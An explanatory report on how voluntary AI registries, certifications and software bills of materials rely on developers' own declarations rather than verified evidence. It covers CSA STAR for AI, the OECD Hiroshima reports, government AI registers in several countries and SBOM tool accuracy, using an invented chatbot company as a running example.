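# Self-Attestation and Verified Compliance in Voluntary AI Registries and Certifications

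## How registries and certificates turn a developer's claim into a public record

An AI registry is a public list of AI systems, or of the organisations behind them, with declared facts such as what each system is for, what data went into it and how the developer tested it. Some registries are compulsory, and many are voluntary. In many of the voluntary ones, the developer fills in a form and the operator publishes the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a registry for its field this way. In certification, a separate body states that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard. People use both kinds of record because they cannot inspect the system themselves.

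Much of what registries and certificates record is the developer's own word. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and finds 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI. Ninety of these provide for self-assessment, thirty allow an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that they select. This is slightly overstated, because the UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself, though only those that companies choose to submit.

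### An invented listing

Tarn Software, an invented company, sells a customer service chatbot. On a voluntary registry's form, it declares that it does not train the chatbot on customers' data, that it tested the chatbot for safety, and that it used only licensed datasets. Someone at the registry checks that the form has a contact name and publishes it without asking for a log, a test report or a licence. Each of the three declarations is a self-attestation, a developer's own statement that it meets a requirement, published or filed without an outside check.

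The same words now look more credible than they would in a sales brochure because the page has a date, a fixed format and another organization's logo, and it sits beside the entries of Tarn's competitors, though none of these features is evidence about the chatbot.

In June an insurer is buying a chatbot. Its purchasing rules require some assurance that suppliers keep client data out of training, and an employee finds Tarn's entry and marks the requirement as met without checking further. Renee Hunter, an executive at the identity company Proof, described this effect for certificates in Biometric Update's *Certification becoming trust signal for procurement and market positioning*, saying that a trust mark "terminates a particular objection in the sales process." Hunter also sits on the board of the Kantara Initiative, which issues such marks, and so has a reason to praise them. But Hunter's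 account of buyers is believable, and a published declaration can settle the same objection with much less verification.

In September Tarn replaces the chatbot's language model and tunes the new one on several months of support conversations, including the insurer's. The listing isn't updated, perhaps because nobody at Tarn remembers the form. Nobody there lied in March, but the listing's first statement is now false, its second describes tests on a model Tarn no longer runs, and its third may no longer be true, depending on what went into the replacement.

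In *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, Merkel (2021) asks, "What about assurances next week?" ISO/IEC 17050-1, the international standard for suppliers' declarations, addresses this on paper by requiring whoever issues a declaration to have procedures for re-evaluating it when something changes. If a registry's operator has not adopted that standard or written a similar rule, re-evaluation depends on the developer remembering to do it.

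### Who does the assessing

Another international standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (SIST, 2020), provides the common vocabulary for all this. Its central term is conformity assessment, the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and it classifies those who carry out the assessment by their interest in the result.

A first-party assessment is done by the person or organization that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. The provider's investors and promoters also count as first parties. So does a consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control, which means Tarn cannot turn its safety tests into outside tests by paying someone else to run them to its instructions. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as the insurer if it sent its own engineers to look at Tarn's training pipeline. The standard also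 counts consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest, but Merkel points out in the slides that third parties have a financial interest in the assessment itself because they are paid for it.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) uses "attestation" for issuing a statement, after a successful assessment, that requirements are met. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party attestation is called a certification. The standard limits "accreditation" to attestation about a body that does assessments, so the term does not apply to an AI system such as a chatbot. In accreditation, one body checks the competence and independence of another and approves it to certify. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) gives the United Kingdom Accreditation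 Service and the Standards Council of Canada as examples of accreditation bodies, and notes that a certifier will typically need such approval before it can offer legitimate certificates.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the standard does. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed their own system for reading emotions from faces, which they had rebuilt from an interactive art installation, against a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They were open about being their own assessors, but in ISO terms "self-certification" is a contradiction, and they had produced a declaration. They covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and concluded that the system satisfied the criteria for both. Its accuracy was 68 per cent overall and 46 per cent on the faces of people over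 seventy. They accepted this gap as a known limitation because they could find no more training data for that group and old people were not the installation's main audience. That was a reasonable decision for an art installation, but a hospital that read only "satisfies the fairness criteria" would not know about the gap or the decision to accept it.

Under the standard, an attestation does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, so if the insurer wants a remedy against Tarn, it should write the promise into the contract. The standard defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness through the provision of objective evidence" and sets no condition on who holds the evidence, so Tarn could verify its own claim from its own logs. When judging registries, it is more useful to define verification narrowly, as comparing a claim with evidence that the claimant does not fully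 control.

### Three things that people call attestation

ISO's definition of attestation covers both a company's claim about itself and an outsider's finding, and engineers use the word in a third sense. A vendor that advertises an "attested" product could mean any of the three.

The United States government has used self-attestation for software security. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the White House budget office told federal agencies in 2022 and 2023 to collect vendors' statements that they had followed NIST's guidance on secure development. It also told the cybersecurity agency CISA to draw up a common form and a central repository. The statements were a condition of selling to the government, so they were not voluntary, but vendors still completed the form themselves.

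When accountants and auditors say "attestation", they mean that an independent outsider examines a company's claim and gives an opinion on whether it is accurate. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022) calls this "third-party attestation or certification".

Hardware attestation, which phones already use, is a signed report from a secure chip stating which code ran on it. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collects recent disputes about it, including complaints that the European Union's age-verification app depends on keys in protected hardware, and therefore on a small number of approved devices. The developers of GrapheneOS, an alternative version of Android, argue there that such systems exist to shut out hardware and software that Apple and Google have not approved. Whatever the merits of that argument, the signature identifies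 only the device and the code, and does not show whether the code does anything objectionable.

For AI, a chip could compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes) of a model's weights and of the code that runs it. An outsider could then confirm that the model in service is the one that somebody tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes the method as close to production, but still one to four years away. The method would have exposed Tarn's swap in September, but it would reveal nothing about licences.

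### Five ways a listing can fail

A system may be missing from the registry. A registry's coverage is the share of systems belonging in it that appear there. Calculating coverage requires a count from another source, such as purchasing records or an app store's catalogue, because the registry doesn't list the missing systems. In a voluntary scheme, a system's absence proves little, since its developer may have stayed out from caution, from indifference or because it has something to hide.

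Completeness is the share of required fields that a developer has filled in, whether or not the answers are true. It is tempting to use as a sign of quality because it is the only measure that anyone can calculate from the registry alone, with a short script. *Position (2026)*, which proposes machine-readable risk files for AI systems, describes the result when nobody verifies the contents as "formally complete but substantively unreliable".

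A statement may be too vague to test, as Tarn's second claim is. "Tested for safety" doesn't specify which version Tarn tested, against what, or what result would have counted as failing. "Licensed datasets" is also vague, because it could include data licensed only for academic research. A careful reader can spot vagueness from the text alone, though two readers may disagree about where it begins. Often the form is at fault, because its questions are too imprecise for even an honest developer to answer precisely. Schwab and colleagues found that safety testing was the most common mechanism in their sample, appearing in twenty-one provisions, and that the great majority of provisions name a mechanism but leave the threshold, the benchmark and the failure condition open.

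A statement in a registry entry may be false. Accuracy is the share of declared facts that match independent evidence, so checking it requires evidence from outside the registry, except when an entry contradicts itself. Selective disclosure is harder to classify, because an entry can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. *Position* lists the usual forms: a developer reports only the favourable metrics or tests on an unrepresentative set.

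A statement may also have been true once but now be out of date. The registry helps a little if it shows when the developer last confirmed the entry. An old date is a reason for caution, though the system may not have changed since then. Even if the date is recent, the developer may have renewed the entry without checking it. To find out whether the statement is still true, a reader needs the system's release history or a test of the current version. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires re-verification after a major model update, but it binds only companies that sell to the government.

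Several kinds of document can support an entry and help with the last three failures. A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, tests and limits. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and an AIBOM extends it to models, datasets, licences and documentation. Provenance is the record of where a model, dataset or component came from and what people did to it afterwards. All of these make a claim more specific and therefore easier to disprove. But the developer usually writes them too, so agreement between Tarn's listing and its model card shows only that Tarn is consistent.

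### Why schemes begin with the developer's word

There are decent reasons to start with self-declaration, and the first is cost. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise officials to look for a "confidence point", where the risk and consequences of non-conformity balance the money and time that everyone spends on demonstrating conformity. Officials estimate this point rather than calculate it from a formula. A declaration is probably enough for a chatbot that gives out shop opening hours, but probably not for one that handles insurance claims.

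Merkel calls self-declaration by far the most common practice for products entering the market worldwide. Some compulsory rules also rely on it. Under the US rules for some radio equipment, as reproduced by FindLaw, the supplier takes the measurements and doesn't have to send the regulator a sample or test data unless the regulator asks. The regulator's power to ask is an important difference from many voluntary registries, where nobody has the power to question a declaration.

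NIST's 2022 guidance recommended that agencies accept a vendor's own attestation unless the risk called for more. It advised against requesting detailed evidence such as threat models, log entries and scan results, which therefore stays with the vendor. These files often contain intellectual property or information useful to attackers, and agencies would need considerable expertise to interpret them. Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) compared this advice with the experience of the Defense Department, which had moved towards independent assessment after finding that self-attestations did not reliably reflect contractors' security.

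Speed and the supply of assessors also affect whether a scheme relies on self-assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, which is binding, most providers of high-risk systems outside the product-safety rules assess their own systems, with an exception for biometrics. The European Commission's *Recital 125* bases this on the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks, and says the arrangement should apply "at least in an initial phase". Such a phase can last for some time, and a 2026 EU regulation amending the Act cites delays in both the technical standards and the national frameworks for conformity assessment.

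Developers can leave a voluntary scheme, so a registry that demanded training logs from the first day might verify every entry but have few of them. Self-assessment can also do some good without verification. When Autischer and colleagues worked through their catalogue, they found that their model's average confidence in its predictions was 27 per cent, which respectable accuracy figures had hidden, and they fixed the problem.

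The size of the burden is still disputed. In January 2026 the US budget office withdrew its software mandate. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's memorandum, which called the process "unproven and burdensome". In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner replied for the industry group SAFECode that its members had not found the attestation especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme produces the evidence anyway. Companies without such a programme presumably found it more burdensome. The charge that the process is "unproven" is harder to answer, because nobody can learn how often the forms are true without comparing them with evidence.

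The standard objection to self-declaration is that false and true claims look alike. Suppose a rival of Tarn's keeps customer data out of training and pays for the separate storage and staff this requires. After September, Tarn does none of this. Both entries read "No", so the insurer cannot tell them apart and has no reason to pay the rival more. The rival then has a little less reason to keep spending. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates self-reported evaluations as highly feasible within a year but adds that they provide "very little confidence" on their own.

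Defenders of declarations can partly answer their critics by noting, as Merkel does, that a public claim, unlike a private assurance, gives competitors, journalists and former employees something to challenge. *Position* would strengthen this by having the developer or an accredited third party digitally sign hashes of the key facts, so that a false claim later becomes "provable rather than merely disputable". This works well for a claim about which model version Tarn tested, but poorly for the claim about customer data, because a signature only fixes what Tarn said and the proof that it was untrue remains on Tarn's servers. Involving outsiders isn't enough by itself either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

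Four questions about a listing are more useful than asking whether anyone has checked it: what evidence the check needs, who controls that evidence, what the check catches, and what it misses. Checking Tarn's first claim might require training logs, or a test of whether the chatbot can repeat a phrase that the insurer planted in its own support conversations. Tarn keeps the logs and can edit them, while the insurer knows what it planted. What a check catches can partly be measured, including its false positive rate, the share of true claims that it wrongly flags as false. The phrase test would miss any training that left no trace in the chatbot's answers.

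## What AI registries collect and what is missing from them

The Cloud Security Alliance opened STAR for AI, its voluntary registry for AI services, in October 2025. It has two levels. Level 1 is based on the company's own answers, which the company can also submit for automated grading. Level 2 adds a certificate or report from an outside firm.

### STAR for AI, level by level

For a Level 1 listing, a company fills in the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire with yes-or-no questions about the security and governance controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the result as documentation "without a third-party audit". Critical AI, an Australian software supplier, has had an entry since February 2026. The Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI* (2026) gives a brief description of the company, the date and the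 questionnaire. The answers may all be true, but a buyer has no independent confirmation of them.

The Cloud Security Alliance admits that self-assessments vary widely in quality and leave customers to interpret them. To address this, it launched Valid-AI-ted for cloud services in June 2025, a tool that uses a large language model to grade the answers. The model scores each question and each group of questions against a standard rubric (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The company receives the detailed report privately and, if it passes, a badge for its public listing. Members use the tool free and can submit as often as they like, while others pay $595 and can revise and resubmit up to ten times. The Alliance extended the tool to AI questionnaires in November 2025.

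Suppose the questionnaire asks Tarn, the invented chatbot company, whether it keeps customers' data out of training. Tarn answers "Yes", and the grader marks this down because it gives no explanation. Tarn then writes that support conversations sit in a separate store, that the training software has no password for it and that the head of engineering reviews access every quarter. This answer would presumably score higher. But if Tarn's engineers had copied the conversations out of that store in September, both answers would be false, and the longer one would mislead a buyer more.

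A language model can judge whether an answer is complete, is clear and addresses the control in question. It can also compare answers. If Tarn wrote elsewhere that it kept conversations for a year "to improve the model", a good grader should flag the contradiction. But the grader has only Tarn's text, so it cannot check whether the separate store exists.

Resubmission has a similar limit, because a less honest company can use it to learn which wording passes. It does help an honest company that answered carelessly see what it left out, and the company may find a control that it never put in place. The Alliance also licenses the rubric and the prompts to software vendors, so a company could consult them while drafting its answers. Buyers who see the badge can't tell how many attempts it took.

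In June the Alliance claimed that the tool gives assurance of "a robust security baseline", which is more than anyone can establish by reading a company's answers. By November it was describing the badge as a sign of "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Completeness and clarity are fair claims, but somebody would have to audit a sample of companies that passed and a sample that failed to find out whether the scores reflect maturity. *Valid-AI-ted* (Reavis, 2025), by the Alliance's chief executive, describes a later version that would draw continuously on audit logs and system settings. That would be a real step towards verification, although the logs would still come from the company's own systems.

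Level 2 involves an outside auditor, whose role has changed since the level opened. Under the original design, set out in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company needed a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation), a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. An accredited auditor had examined the management system, but the scheme required no check of the answers about particular controls beyond the language model's scoring. A company could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set dates for fixing them.

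The current routes are stricter because an outsider now also assesses the controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing*, an accredited firm extends the company's existing ISO certificate or SOC 2 report (an outside accountant's report on a supplier's controls) to cover the AI Controls Matrix. The questionnaire must still pass the automated grading.

Early Level 2 entries are easy to misread. One belongs to Andesite, which sells investigation software to security teams. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Andesite* (2024) gives the basis for the level as a graded questionnaire and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Andesite says in its press release that it earned the level after "an independent assessment of the company's AI security, risk management, and governance practices". An accredited auditor had certified the management system,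 but a reader could easily conclude that the auditor had also reviewed the questionnaire.

The registry as a whole is large, but its AI part started small. In June 2025, Reavis put the total at more than 4,000 assessments, but these covered cloud services and predated STAR for AI. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two companies to reach Level 2 for AI, in November 2025. Andesite called itself the third in a release dated January 2025, evidently a misprint for January 2026, since the level did not exist a year earlier. Measuring the registry's coverage would require the number of AI services that could have joined, as well as an exact count of today's listings.

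### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code, and it published the first 19 reports in early May. These reports mostly cover how a whole organisation manages risk, whereas a STAR listing covers a service.

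The original HAIP form had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how the organisation tests for risk, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. It invited open-ended answers and set no page limit. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports filed by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and 18 of the filers had at least 250 employees. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable".

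A reader who wants to compare two developers' testing may find a paragraph of policy in one report and several pages about a named model in the other. Bogen and colleagues consider this flexibility in reporting an asset because it lets very different organisations take part, but also an obstacle to comparison. They also found that writing a report is useful within the organisation. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed eleven of the filers, met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

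Filers must attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting information, and it may remove an organisation whose report is untrue or whose conduct doesn't match it, but the rules do not require anyone to look for untrue reports. In the disclaimer on its current list, the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication.

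The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* analysed the first 20 reports in 2025, relying on what developers had written about themselves. The press release, reposted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports can show that many developers report adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), but not that their systems have become more secure.

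The OECD launched a simpler version of the form in May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI. By 19 November its list held 35 reports from 2026, compared with 25 from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea have filed reports in both years.

At the launch of the scheme's new version, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file under it. About 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by 19 November. Amazon, Mistral AI and Capgemini were among those that did not. Some may have filed under another name or may still be waiting for publication, and a pledge is a weak obligation. The rate among all eligible developers must be far lower, since these organisations had publicly promised to take part.

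In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, outside researchers led from Stanford University score large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average had fallen from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies, so the drop does not only reflect developers disclosing less. Developers revealed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models, which are also areas where outsiders have little other evidence. Because the index measures disclosure, a developer can earn a point for a statement that nobody has checked.

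### Counting the systems that are not there

Registers that governments keep of their own AI are easier to test for coverage than the voluntary ones, because auditors and researchers can start from a list of public bodies. The best count comes from the Netherlands, where in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used, and compared the answers with the public Algorithm Register. Its report, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, counts 433 systems, of which 5 per cent, or about 22, were in the register, although registration was not yet a legal duty.

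That figure is slightly unfair to the register, because the 433 include 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already shut down, and it is debatable whether a public register needs either. Removing both leaves about 125 systems. If all 22 registered systems were among them, coverage would still be under a fifth. But the auditors relied on what the organisations told them, so the count omits any system that an organisation forgot or didn't regard as AI.

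The auditors also found a reason to distrust the risk labels. Organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", and they said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that the government assesses its own risks and that a minimal-risk label exempts a system from some requirements. The EU's AI Act attaches further conditions to high-risk systems, which strengthens the incentive to understate risk. A register limited to high-risk systems could therefore look complete even though the systems that most needed an entry had been mislabelled and left out.

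The British register has more entries but no comparable count. Public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has become mandatory for central government. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 records as of April 2026, up from just over 70 in May 2025. It also reports that departments met a target to publish records for all "identified in-scope" tools by the end of 2025.

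The target covered only tools that officials had identified by March 2025, and it left out the departments' associated public bodies. Government bodies map their own tools, in some cases with help from the Government Digital Service, which runs the standard. The service claims in its roadmap that the published records give "a full picture" of data and algorithms in central government services. But two months after the deadline, a minister conceded to Parliament that no single mandatory mechanism "centrally tallies every operational tool" (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). Without that tally, officials can show that they published what they had identified, but they can't say what share of the tools in use this was.

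Murray also explained that the government enforces the rule through funding. A team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool within the standard's scope. This is a sensible place for a check, since few teams will ignore the people who approve their budget. It probably works less well for tools that cost nothing extra, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already has. Because the team gets its money on a promise to publish, somebody also has to check later that the record appeared.

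### What the Australian researchers found

Since February 2025, Australia has required most of its federal departments and agencies to publish an AI transparency statement, a short account of how the body uses and governs AI. The requirement comes from a policy that carries no penalties, excludes defence and intelligence bodies, and only encourages government corporations to comply. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested the requirement six months after it took effect.

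When the researchers began, they could find no central collection of the statements and no public list of the bodies required to publish one. They took a list of federal entities from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 of them to websites, and searched those sites with a program and by hand. After they published early results, the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, shared its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers understood that the agency considered all 92 compliant.

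Weatherall and colleagues could find no statement or website for one of the 92, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014 according to the government's directory. They also found 23 bodies that had statements but were not on the agency's list, and thought the policy should bind most of them. They could find no statement from another 30 bodies that were possibly within scope, including the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency.

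If all 30 belonged on the agency's list, its 92 out of 92 would become 92 out of 122, or about 75 per cent. That figure is rough because some of the 30 may be exempt for good reasons. The researchers accept, for example, that the Human Rights Commission might need its independence from such a policy, though they find its lack of a statement "slightly ironic". The agency's rate was 100 per cent because its list contained only bodies already recorded as having published.

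Unlike the Dutch figures, which count systems, the Australian figures count bodies. A single statement may cover one chatbot or forty tools, so most systems could go undescribed even if every agency published a statement. Of the 110 statements in the final collection, 14 reported no use of AI, and in five more the researchers could not tell whether the body used it. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the official standard. The Treasury's, for example, ruled out any use of AI that people interact with directly, or are significantly affected by, "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never interacts with the Treasury's AI, that the effects are small, or that the effects are large and a person is involved. Weatherall and colleagues blame the standard, which combines three questions into one, and call the result "literal compliance".

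### American audits and the effect of compulsion

An executive order of 2020 and a law of 2022 require US federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 inventories gave comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. In a separate 2024 audit, the office examined the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, and officials said that one of them was not AI. The department's review process for new entries did not confirm that a listed use was AI.

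These audits mainly test whether the listed entries are complete and accurate, because an auditor who starts from the inventory cannot find a tool that an agency left out. Over-reporting also makes coverage harder to judge, because each entry that is not AI raises the total and can hide the fact that a system is missing.

The American inventories are required by law. Britain and Australia rely on government policy, with a budget check in the British case. STAR for AI and the Hiroshima reports are voluntary, as the Dutch register was in 2024. Compulsion seems to bring in more entries. In Australia about 100 bodies had no statement, but roughly 70 of them were either clearly not bound by the policy or possibly covered by another body's statement. The British total rose by more than half in under a year, although that period also included a publication target and a support campaign. Compulsion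 has not produced a reliable total against which to measure entries. The British government has no central tally, and the Australian agency's list of bound bodies included a defunct agency and apparently omitted several bodies that belonged on it.

### Whether an incomplete register is still useful

Defenders of public registers can reasonably reply that a single entry can be useful even if the register is incomplete. IP Australia, the country's patent and trade mark office, says in its statement that members of the public directly use its fully automated tool for checking trade marks. That is useful for an applicant to know, even if many other agencies have published nothing. The OECD's article on the British standard argues that earlier openness might have let outsiders spot some of the problems in past failures, including the algorithm that estimated English exam grades in 2020, before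 they did harm. This is plausible, but it depends on officials publishing early and choosing to include the troublesome system.

There is little evidence about how AI registers affect their readers. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the British records increase public understanding and trust, but its roadmap gives no results and reports only that the evaluation produced "insights" for future reporting. Trust would also be an awkward measure of success, because confidently worded false entries might raise it as much as true ones until the errors were discovered.

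People must first be able to find the entries. When Weatherall and colleagues first searched as a technically able member of the public might, their program retrieved the text of only 29 Australian statements. Very few statements had a link in the site's main menu, where the official standard recommends putting one. The researchers recommend a single public page that names every body the policy binds and every body complying voluntarily, with a link to each statement. This would take little extra work, since agencies already have to email their links to the Digital Transformation Agency. It would also let anyone see which of the bound bodies had published nothing, and challenge the list if it left out a body.

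## Checking a component list against the software: bills of materials

A software bill of materials is easier to check than most declarations, because an outsider with access to the software can run a program that lists its components and compare the result with the developer's list. By December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make such a list compulsory for software sold in the EU, according to *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026). US federal agencies can ask for one in a contract, and some open-source projects publish one voluntarily.

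### What an entry contains

Most lists use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. The file begins with details of the list itself, such as its date and the tool that made it, and then has an entry for each component. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, reproduce part of a list for deepface, an open-source program for recognising faces. In simplified form, one entry looks like this:

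| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | facenet-pytorch |
| Version | 2.5.3 |
| Author | Tim Esler |
| Licence | MIT |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 |

The identifier shows that the package comes from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The entry names an author, but US guidance calls for the supplier, who may be somebody else. That guidance, which the telecommunications agency NTIA issued in 2021, sets seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another unique identifier, its relationship to other components, the list's author, and the time the list was written. A 2025 draft from CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would add each component's licence and hash.

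Component lists often omit the supplier. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) collected the lists that GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, generates automatically for 10,000 popular projects. None met the NTIA minimum, because GitHub's tool had left out the supplier, an omission that the projects' developers could not have fixed by being more honest.

### Writing the second list

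The checker can start from the source code, a lockfile or the finished program. Source code usually comes with a manifest, in which the developers list the packages they chose, often with a range of acceptable versions. Those packages bring in others, called transitive dependencies, which the manifest omits. A lockfile is more useful because it records every package, direct or transitive, with the exact version that the package manager selected. The finished program is closest to what the customer runs, but developers often compress or merge code before release, which can erase the package names.

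The checker runs a generator on one of these sources and then pairs the entries in the two lists. Pairing is difficult because the same package can appear under different names. Python programmers install "opencv-python" but refer to it in their code as "cv2", and GitHub's tool may put "pip:" in front of a name. Wang and colleagues removed such differences and then scored each possible pair from 0 to 1 on name, version and identifier. They accepted a pair if the names matched exactly and the three scores added up to at least 2.

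An entry that appears only on the developer's list may be false, and an entry that appears only on the checker's list may be one the developer left out. The checker then compares the remaining fields of the entries that appear on both lists, since a list can name the right package but give the wrong licence or supplier.

These checks require access to the software. Tarn, the invented chatbot company, runs its product on its own servers, so the insurer that buys the service has no program to scan. Tarn could send a component list, but the insurer would have nothing to compare it with unless Tarn also handed over its code or lockfile. Most of the research uses open-source projects, which are easier to check because anyone can inspect their code.

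### Precision and recall

Researchers score a list with two numbers. Precision is the share of listed components that are really in the software, and recall is the share of components in the software that are on the list:

precision = correct entries ÷ all entries on the list

recall = correct entries ÷ all components in the software

Suppose Tarn's software has ten components and its list has eight entries, six of them correct. Precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent, and recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60 per cent. Two entries are false and four components are missing. Neither number is enough alone. If Tarn listed only one component, and listed it correctly, it would score 100 per cent for precision but 10 per cent for recall. Recall matters more to a buyer who wants to know whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product, because a search of the list cannot find a component that isn't there.

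To calculate either number, somebody has to know what the software really contains. A second generated list is only another estimate.

### How far the generators agree

Wang and colleagues ran six bill-of-materials generators on 3,287 popular GitHub projects written mainly in C or C++, Java or Python. They used the versions current in October 2024 and repeated the test with those of October 2025, which produced 55,444 lists. For every pair of tools, they divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list, then averaged the results. In the first round, average agreement was 7.84 per cent for C and C++, 10.09 per cent for Python and 12.77 per cent for Java. A year later, all three figures were slightly lower.

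Someone who picks two good tools will see more agreement than these averages suggest. Syft and cdxgen agreed on 64 per cent of Java packages, while no pair that included ScanCode agreed on much more than 3 per cent. Agreement also depends on the matching rule. Two of the tools agreed on 76 per cent of C and C++ packages when a matching name was enough, but on less than 3 per cent under the researchers' stricter rule, largely because one of the tools seldom records the identifier. Still, the disagreement is too widespread to blame on one bad tool or one strict rule. When the researchers compared each tool with its own version from a year earlier, the two versions agreed on only about half of the packages on average.

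Because tools can agree and still be wrong, Wang and colleagues also built a reference list for 100 of the Python projects. They read the projects' dependency files and the import statements in the code, looked up suppliers and licences in official sources, and had two people check every entry. The finished list contained 660 packages. GitHub's tool did best, with a precision of 74 per cent and a recall of 58.5 per cent, although it produced usable lists for only 36 of the projects. The other tools' recall ranged from zero to 43 per cent. ScanCode found none of the packages; half of its lists named only the project itself, and the other half named only ScanCode.

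Microsoft's tool was the most accurate on licences, and it got only 18.5 per cent of them right. It filled in the supplier for 62 per cent of Python packages in the larger sample, but its accuracy on suppliers in the hand-checked projects was under 10 per cent. A registry that counted filled fields would have rewarded the tool despite these errors.

The accuracy test was small, covered one language and excluded projects over ten megabytes. It was also strict about versions. Three-quarters of the packages had no fixed version in the project's own files, and a tool scored a point for each of these only if it left the version blank. The precision figures may also be somewhat too low, because a tool that correctly listed a transitive dependency missing from the reference list would have lost marks.

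These error rates matter to anyone who uses a generator to check declarations. If a vendor supplied a perfect list of 100 components and a checker ran GitHub's tool with the precision and recall it achieved here, the tool would find about 58 of them and add about 20 that are not in the software. The vendor would seem to have invented 42 components, a false positive rate of 42 per cent, and to have hidden 20, although its list was correct.

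### What a lockfile changes

Much of the disagreement between the tools comes from their input. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) ran two popular generators, Syft and Trivy, on 1,936 lockfiles instead of manifests. The lockfiles came from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects and listed more than 270,000 dependencies in total. After the researchers removed some platform labels from the Ruby versions, the two tools' lists of names and versions were identical and matched the lockfiles completely.

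That is an impressive result, but the researchers assumed the lockfile was correct, so it shows that the tools can read a lockfile, not that the lockfile describes the finished product. Lockfiles also don't list licences or suppliers, and many projects don't have one. The researchers could automatically generate a lockfile for 96 per cent of the Rust projects without one, but for only 19 per cent of the Python ones, because Python developers use many incompatible build tools.

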